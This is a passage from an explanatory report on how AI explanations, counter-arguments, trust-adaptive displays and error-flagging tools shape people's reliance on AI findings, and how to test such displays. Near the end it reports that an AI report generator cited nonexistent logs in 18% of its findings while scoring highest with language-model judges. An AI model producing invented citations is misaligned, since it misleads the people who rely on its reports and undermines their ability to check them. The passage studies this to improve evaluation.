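The study also shows that feeling you understand an AI's reasoning is weak evidence that you do. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the justifications from the question and the answer alone, so they weren't based on R1's reasoning.

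People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. However, they judged more answers correctly when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). This suggests that confusion can be a useful warning, and that polishing a trace until everyone finds it clear might remove that warning. The comparison doesn't show that confusing traces are better, because the problems differed between the two groups.

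### What makes a counter-argument useful

For two-sided arguments, the study prompted the model to explain why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect, in up to 250 words each. The model produced a case against every answer, including the correct ones. In a published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that the AI had made any of them.

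A list like that applies to almost any integral, so the reader learns little from it about this one. A counter-argument helps her tell a right answer from a wrong one only if it tends to look stronger when the answer is wrong. "The analysis may contain errors" doesn't help, because it applies equally well to a right answer. A more useful counter-argument would be "Payment records show 40 orders from sessions that the log counts as abandoned", because she can check the claim and wouldn't expect to see it if the log were complete.

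Two-sided arguments also double the reading, and they may make people doubt themselves when they were right to be confident. Among participants who said they already knew how to solve a problem, accuracy was 80.0% when they saw only the answer and 61.5% when they saw the two-sided arguments. The second figure is consistent with 8 correct judgements out of 13, so the difference is very weak evidence, but it is a reason to test counter-arguments on experts before showing them to experts by default.

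### Matching the explanation to the reader's trust

A system could choose which side's arguments to show based on how much the reader currently trusts it, instead of showing everyone both sides. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with members of the public who answered science questions and doctors who diagnosed simulated patients. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

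Doctors' trust on one problem predicted their behaviour on the next. When trust was high, they accepted 26% of the wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own first answer, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of the right ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5 and reasons against it when trust was above 8. In the most realistic test, 60 people answered the science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and half of them had the adaptive version. The figures cover problems on which the person and the model initially disagreed.

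| | No adaptation | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These are large improvements, and the earlier experiments with a simulated AI found similar ones. But the explanations may have changed people's trust, so the people who still reported low or high trust in the adaptive group may have differed from those in the other group. Waiting may also have contributed, since readers of the supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no added text reduced overreliance when trust was high.

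Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-arguments did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that readers may stop evaluating counter-arguments closely when they always appear. The same could happen with any display that attaches a routine list of caveats to each finding.

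The method needs information that most products don't have. Participants rated their trust after every problem and immediately learned who had been right, whereas the manager may wait months to learn whether the delivery charge mattered. The researchers also tried inferring trust from earlier results instead of asking for ratings, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with people's ratings (r = 0.51). No method identified moments of high or low trust well, and all scored 0.5 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect.

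High trust can also be warranted. If the system is much more accurate than the reader, pushing her to doubt it could make her decisions worse. A system that shows its weaknesses only to people who trust it could be used to manipulate them. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. For an evidence chain, it seems safer to show everyone the caveats that could change the decision and adapt only the optional detail to each reader's trust.

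### Contrasting the answer with what the reader probably thinks

An explanation can also address the mistake a reader is most likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* with 628 people, who chose exercises from a list of seven for fictional characters.

One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. A model trained on other people's choices predicted that most people would pick resistance training for her, while the AI recommended Pilates. The ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of Pilates. The contrastive explanation named resistance training as the popular choice and covered only the difference between the two, which was flexibility.

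Participants did 14 tasks with help and then five without it. The table gives averages adjusted for their performance beforehand.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct afterwards, without help | 32% | 39% | 47% |
| Correct during the tasks with help | – | 58% | 56% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 58% | 58% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast than from the ordinary explanation (p = .02), but they were no better at rejecting the AI's wrong suggestions. Learning could still improve their judgement later, when they know enough to spot an error unaided. The study measured learning only within a single session, so we don't know whether it lasts.

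The contrasts failed to reduce overreliance partly because of how the researchers designed the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the most popular wrong exercise and contrasted it with the next most popular wrong one. A contrast that included the right answer might have helped more, but a real system that hasn't detected its error has no reliable way to include that answer.

The main difficulty is finding out what readers usually think, which takes data from people who have done the task unaided. Buçinca and colleagues also tried asking participants to choose first, then contrasting the AI's answer with their choice. This avoids having to predict their choice, but participants felt less competent and less free in their choices, and they didn't learn significantly more than with ordinary explanations.

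In the web shop, a contrast would work better for correcting a known misreading than for explaining an unknown cause. A team that has seen several managers mistake 31.3% for a share of carts could write: "You may read this as a share of carts. It is a share of all sessions; as a share of carts, the loss is 46.5%." The team knows both the likely mistake and the right answer, so the contrast can't mislead in the way that the AI's wrong recommendations did.

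### Tools that flag suspect steps

Software can also check the reasoning and mark the steps that look wrong. Law and colleagues' red marks were always right because the researchers placed them. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool called ReasonDiag that finds errors automatically.

ReasonDiag splits a reasoning trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims. To check logical steps, a language model translates the sentences into formulas, and a program called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises. The display colours suspect steps red, draws lines to the later steps that depend on them and shows the reason for each flag.

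One of the traces in the study tried to answer a question about a baseball player on the 1977 New York Yankees. The model first recalled some statistics with the remark "but I'm not sure". Later steps used the same figures as established facts, although nothing in between had confirmed them. A participant discovered this by following the lines from step to step. A reader who saw only the last few steps would not have seen the earlier doubt.

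The researchers compared the tool's flags with human labels for 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces. They also tested GPT-5 with a simple prompt asking whether each sentence was wrong.

| | Share of errors flagged | Share of flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 with a simple request | 65.8% | 43.2% |

In a trace with ten errors, ReasonDiag would find about eight, but the reader would have to check about 26 flags to identify them. GPT-5 would find six or seven with about 15 flags. The reader would therefore check about 11 more flags with ReasonDiag, the more elaborate tool, to find one or two more errors. That may be worthwhile before an expensive redesign but not for a routine weekly report.

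The tool's design causes many of its false flags. It marks a factual claim as an error when sources conflict or when it finds no sources, and it fails any logical step that relies on an unstated assumption. The rule for logical steps should help it catch missing premises, but it will also flag the harmless ones that every readable explanation leaves out. Pressing models to look for missing premises had the same drawback.

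There is little evidence yet about how the flags affect readers. Sixteen people used the tool on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues didn't compare these participants with people who read the plain text, or count how many real errors the participants found and how many false flags they dismissed. The study also can't show whether people read unflagged steps less carefully, which matters because about one error in five gets no flag. Some participants found the lines between steps too dense to follow.

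Highlighting supporting evidence has a related risk. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, cite work by Nguyen and colleagues on highlighted reasoning. The highlights could help people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones more persuasive.

Conklin and North propose to reduce the work of checking by ranking the steps. For a step v, the score is

S(v) = U(v) × D(v)

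where U is a measure of how uncertain the step is and D is the weight of the conclusions that depend on it. They describe this as a design hypothesis and have no results from users yet. It nevertheless gives a sensible order for the web shop. The whole chain depends on the count of 626 sessions, but an analyst can make that count nearly certain. The premise that shoppers would accept the delivery charge if they saw it earlier is uncertain, and the entire predicted gain depends on it, so the manager should examine it first. The ranking can include that premise, however, only if someone has written it down.

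## Testing whether a display calibrates trust

Flags, counter-arguments and contrasts have each helped some readers and done little for others, so the web shop's team can't assume that its layered display will work. The team should test the display before shipping it, with the kind of readers who will use it and the kind of findings it will show.

### How much a display could gain

Before any experiment, Guo and colleagues recommend calculating how much a reader could gain from the available information. A reader who knows nothing about an individual finding can still follow a fixed policy, such as accepting every finding. The potential gain is the difference in performance between the best fixed policy and the best possible use of the information. If that difference is small, no explanation can add much.

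Suppose the shop earns $100 when the manager acts on a right finding, loses $400 when she acts on a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses when she rejects a finding. Perfect knowledge of which findings are right then sets an upper limit, in dollars per finding:

| System is right | Accept everything | Accept only right findings | Most a display could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 80 | 80 |
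| 95% | 75 | 95 | 20 |
| 99% | 95 | 99 | 4 |

When a system is 99% accurate, even a perfect display might not be worth the time it takes to read. Readers may do worse than if they accepted every finding, by rejecting too many correct ones. In that case, stating the system's accuracy in one sentence might help as much as an explanation.

The next step is to run a pilot without explanations, to see what readers already get right. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Adding explanations changed accuracy by no more than two points in either direction. A pilot could have predicted this, because people deciding without explanations already used nearly all the relevant information that most of the explanations contained.

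### Readers and findings

Test readers should resemble the people who will use the display. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and that 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The web shop should recruit product managers rather than crowd workers, who don't know about the courier strike and lose nothing if the shop pays for a needless redesign. It should treat analysts as a separate group because they can run checks that managers can't.

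Some of the findings should come from the system's past output, after an analyst has redone the work and marked each one right or wrong. Others should have one flaw planted in each chain, so that the team knows exactly where the error is. Someone outside the design team should plant the flaws, since designers will tend to choose errors their display makes easy to see.

| Link | Planted flaw | What would expose it |
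|---|---|---|
| Observation | "South Africa has the largest loss", when another country's is larger | The same percentage for every country |
| Data | The count of mobile sessions leaves out tablets | The values that the filter dropped |
| Mechanism | "A comparison of carts shows that the fee drives shoppers away", from a comparison that ignored basket size | The factors that the comparison held constant |
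| Impact | "Dropping the fee would bring in $990", with no mention of the $1,200 it would cost to deliver existing orders free | The costs that the estimate includes |

A flaw has to be large enough to make the conclusion wrong. If the missing tablets change the figure by only one point, a manager who accepts the finding has made no mistake. Several flaws should also be omissions, because readers of the moral judgements noticed omissions far less often than contradictions.

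Each flawed evidence chain needs a matching version on the same topic without the flaw. Half the readers see only the flawed version, and the other half see only the sound one. If readers accept the sound version more often, the flaw explains the difference, because the topic is the same.

About half the findings shown in a test should be wrong, even if the real system does much better. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* uses this proportion because, with a nearly perfect AI, people who accept every answer are usually right and every display looks good. Each participant saw the same four problems plus four drawn at random. The shared problems kept differences in difficulty from favouring one display, and the random ones made the results less dependent on a small hand-picked set.

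### Running the comparison

The team should randomly assign readers to see either the new display or the same conclusions alone, without mentioning which version it hopes will do better. Without the conclusions-only group, the team can't tell whether the display helped.

For each finding, the manager should first record what she would do without the system: approve a redesign, run a trial or leave the page alone. She then sees the output and decides again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a sequence, at least in part. However, people who have just committed to a decision may read the output differently from people who haven't. If the real product won't require a first decision, a small extra group should see the output without making one.

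Chat logs can't replace this record after launch. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they show what users write next but little about their private beliefs or later decisions. A manager who types "thanks" may then approve the redesign or ignore it.

### Six measures and their faults

| Measure | What the team records | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | A rating after each finding or at the end | It can rise while decisions stay the same or get worse |
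| Perceived accuracy | The reader's estimate of how often the system is right | A correct average doesn't identify the wrong findings |
| Error detection | Share of flawed chains in which she reports an error, minus the same share for clean chains | The question puts her on the alert |
| Acceptance | Shares of right and wrong findings accepted, kept separate | It may reflect what she already believed |
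| Final decision quality | Share of correct decisions, or their average payoff | Gains on right findings can hide losses on wrong ones |
| Time | Minutes per decision | A fast decision may be well informed or careless |

Stated trust is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, it explained only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites criticisms of rating scales, including unreliability, bias and misread questions, and measures reliance instead. But a rise in reliance alone doesn't show calibration either.

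High trust can also accompany poor work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a test in which people marked arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, in medical recordings. They rated their trust in the AI's predictions at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without. The researchers concluded that one participant's trust was misplaced, because that person sounded convinced in their comments but had subpar results.

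*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses perceived accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. This measure is useful because the team can compare it with the system's true accuracy.

To measure error detection, the test should also ask readers which step is faulty, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. Only half the readers should get this question, and only after they have decided whether to accept the finding. If they accept fewer wrong findings than the other half from the second chain onwards, the question has changed their behaviour, and the team should use the half that wasn't asked to estimate how readers ordinarily use the display.

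### When final accuracy hides the change

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Seven of the suggestions were correct. Some people saw no explanation, some saw the parts of the photograph that mattered most to the AI, some saw similar photographs, and some saw both.

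Two measures use the first decision. Relative AI reliance counts only cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right advice / such cases

Relative self-reliance counts only cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong:

relative self-reliance = right answers kept / such cases

| | Final accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
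|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted parts | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Final accuracy varied by only 3.5 points across groups, but people who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, abandoned correct answers more often than people who saw no explanation (95% interval for the difference, 1.0 to 24.6 points). They also seemed more likely to follow correct advice, although that increase was statistically clear only in comparison with people who saw highlighting alone, or with that group and the no-explanation group combined. A team that measured only final accuracy would have missed both differences. Confidence ratings would not have helped, since average confidence rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale in every group.

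Both measures use few cases per person, because the AI gave only five wrong suggestions and some people were already wrong on those. Casolin and colleagues scored a person with no relevant cases at 50%, which pulls group averages towards that value. Pooling everyone's cases avoids this, but relative AI reliance then gives more weight to people who start out wrong more often, and relative self-reliance gives more weight to people who start out right more often. Either method is defensible, but the team should choose one before seeing the data.

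The time a display adds can be judged only alongside the other measures. If a display raises correct decisions from 70 to 75 in 100 and adds two minutes to each decision, the shop spends 200 more minutes to get five more decisions right, or 40 minutes for each. That is a small amount of time when the decision is about a redesign, but a lot when it is about a weekly report.

### From the test to the real system

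The share of accepted answers that are wrong, which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* calls false trust, also depends on p, the share of the system's answers that are right. With H and F again for the shares of right and wrong answers accepted,

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p) · F / [p · H + (1 − p) · F]

The test fixes p, the share of answers that are right, at one half, but in use p is the system's actual accuracy. Readers of the reasoning trace accepted 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so 41.9% of the answers they accepted in the test were wrong. If they accepted answers at the same rates from a system that is right 95% of the time, about 3.7% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

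Someone who accepted everything from that system would reach 5%, so the second figure is less reassuring than it seems. The table applies the same experiment's acceptance rates to both levels of accuracy and adds the payoffs assumed earlier.

| | Accepted answers that are wrong: half right | 95% right | Payoff per finding: half right | 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.0% | 5.0% | −$150 | $75 |
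| Bare answer | 47.3% | 4.5% | −$78 | $47 |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% | 3.7% | −$71 | $60 |
| Arguments for and against | 40.9% | 3.5% | −$60 | $55 |

The ranking of the displays depends on the system's accuracy. When half the answers are right, readers lose the least money with the two-sided arguments. At 95% accuracy, they earn more with the trace because they reject fewer right answers, and they earn the most by accepting everything. The differences between displays are too uncertain to show which is best, but a team should do the same calculation for its own system, reporting H and F separately and then working out the payoff at that system's accuracy.

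This assumes that readers accept the same shares of right and wrong answers when errors become rare, but they may not. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, examined data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed them less often but raised more false alarms.

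Looking for diseased cells differs from checking an argument, and the students knew in advance what proportion of the cells were diseased. Still, if one finding in twenty is wrong, managers will probably miss a larger share of the wrong findings than a test in which half are wrong would suggest. Asking several managers to vote may not help. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, a majority vote among seven people missed even more of them than an individual did, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people lean towards.

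### How many readers

Suppose readers accept 54% of wrong findings with the bare output, and the team wants to know whether the new display cuts that to 44%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, each group needs

n = [1.96 · √(2 · 0.49 · 0.51) + 0.84 · √(0.54 · 0.46 + 0.44 · 0.56)]² / 0.10² ≈ 392

judgments of wrong findings. (The 0.49 is the average of the two rates.)

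Those judgments can't all count as separate evidence if each person makes several, because some people accept nearly everything and others almost nothing. With m judgments per person and a correlation of r between one person's judgments, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) · r. For four wrong findings each and a correlation of 0.1,

392 × (1 + 3 × 0.1) / 4 ≈ 128 people per group

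or 256 for the two groups. Twenty wrong findings each would cut this to 57 per group, though tired readers may behave differently by the end. No number of findings would bring it below 40.

With 25 people per display and four wrong answers each, as in the exam-problem experiment, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% only if the true rate drops to about 32% or lower. Measuring discrimination, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong findings, requires more judgments because both rates are subject to chance error. If readers accept 75% of right findings with both displays, detecting a ten-point change in discrimination requires roughly 680 judgments of right findings and as many of wrong ones per group, before allowing for repeated judgments by the same person.

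The formula also explains why the test should contain so many errors. If 95% of the findings were right, readers would have to judge 7,840 per group to reach 392 wrong ones. A practical compromise is to make half the findings wrong in the main test, then give a smaller group a long session with few errors to see how far their attention drops.

### Fixing the analysis beforehand

Six measures, four links and two kinds of reader give 48 possible results, and at the 5% level two or three of them would look significant by chance alone. Before the test, the team should therefore choose one main measure and write down how they will analyse it.

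*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gives an example of such a plan. Before the experiment, the researchers registered their predictions that people would bid less to use an AI tool as it made more errors, and less still when the errors came on easy tasks. Each prediction specifies a behaviour, a direction and a comparison, so the data could prove it wrong. Casolin and colleagues, by contrast, describe their analysis as exploratory and chose their comparisons afterwards, so their results are better for suggesting ideas than for approving a product.

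For the web shop, the plan might read: "The main measure is payoff per finding at the system's real accuracy. We will ship the display if it beats the bare output on this measure and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. We will not ship it if it makes readers accept more chains with a flaw in any one of the four links." The last condition needs enough flawed chains per link, or chance could easily trigger it. The plan should also specify whom to exclude, such as people who skip the instructions, and how to treat unfinished sessions.

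### Twelve experts and twelve engineers

Most teams can't recruit 256 product managers and may be tempted to ask a few experts to rate the output instead. In *Insights Generator*, Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026) evaluated the same kind of report using both ratings and results.

Their system reads hundreds of logs from an AI agent's runs and reports recurring failures. Each finding closely resembles an evidence chain, giving the share of runs affected, quotes from cited logs, a likely mechanism and a suggested fix. They compared the system with a simpler setup in which the coding tool Claude Code used several AI agents to read the same logs.

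Twelve experts rated 23 findings from the two systems for correctness, depth, evidence and usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced each one. Insights Generator averaged 4.25 and the simpler system averaged 4.22. The experts barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10). Averaging all twelve experts' ratings gave moderately reliable scores, but a single expert's rating of a finding would have been very unreliable.

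In a separate experiment, 12 software engineers each received a report from one of the two systems, again without knowing which. They had 90 minutes to improve a spreadsheet-editing agent by changing its prompts and the code around the model. The researchers then ran each modified agent three times on 100 new tasks.

| | Tasks passed | Gain over the unmodified agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 27.0% | – |
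| Simpler system's report | 43.2% | 16.2 points |
| Insights Generator's report | 57.4% | 30.4 points |

The difference between the two reports was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 24.8 (p = .016). It remained significant when the researchers left out any one engineer. So the ratings didn't distinguish between two reports that led to quite different results.

Only six engineers used each report, and all six had the same copy, so the experiment compared two reports more than two systems. Nobody worked without a report, so the value of having one is unknown. It may be modest, because in an automated version of the test, a coding agent with neither logs nor a report raised the pass rate from about 41% to 80% in one trial. The paper also gives a pass rate of 44% for the unmodified agent on 50 practice tasks, which makes the two reports' gains less certain than the difference between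 them. On a harder set of office tasks, 16 other engineers reached 20.5% with Insights Generator's report and 18.4% with the other, a difference that chance could explain (p = .053). Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which developed Insights Generator.

The ratings and the results also measured different things. The experts scored each finding separately, but an engineer could benefit from one good finding and ignore the rest, so a report's usefulness may depend more on its best finding than on its average one.

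Ratings by language models had a clearer fault. Manglik and colleagues removed findings that a separate check had marked as unsupported, then asked two models to compare the filtered and unfiltered reports. The models preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 rounds. In another test, the version of the system that scored highest on the models' rubric cited nonexistent logs in 18% of its findings. A coding agent using that version's reports solved 19 of 144 tasks, fewer than the unmodified agent's average of 31. The models had scored a report from a run with a larger budget, and the task result comes from one trial, but a scoring method that ignores invented citations is a poor measure of the quality of a report's evidence.

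Expert ratings can still help catch unclear wording or a useless suggestion before a trial. But the decision to ship shouldn't be based on those ratings or on which format readers prefer, because neither shows what people do with the output.

The engineers could try a suggested fix on practice tasks and drop it if it failed, so a wrong finding wasted some of their time. Their scores therefore don't measure whether they could recognise a wrong finding by reading it. The web shop's manager may have to judge findings that way, because it takes weeks to find out whether a redesign works.

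The shop can get closer to her situation by using old findings it has already tested in a trial. Managers who weren't involved would see each finding as it stood before the trial, with either the new display or the bare output, and choose what to do. The team would then score their choices against what happened. There may be only a dozen such cases, too few to replace the planted flaws, but each has a known result that the design team didn't invent.
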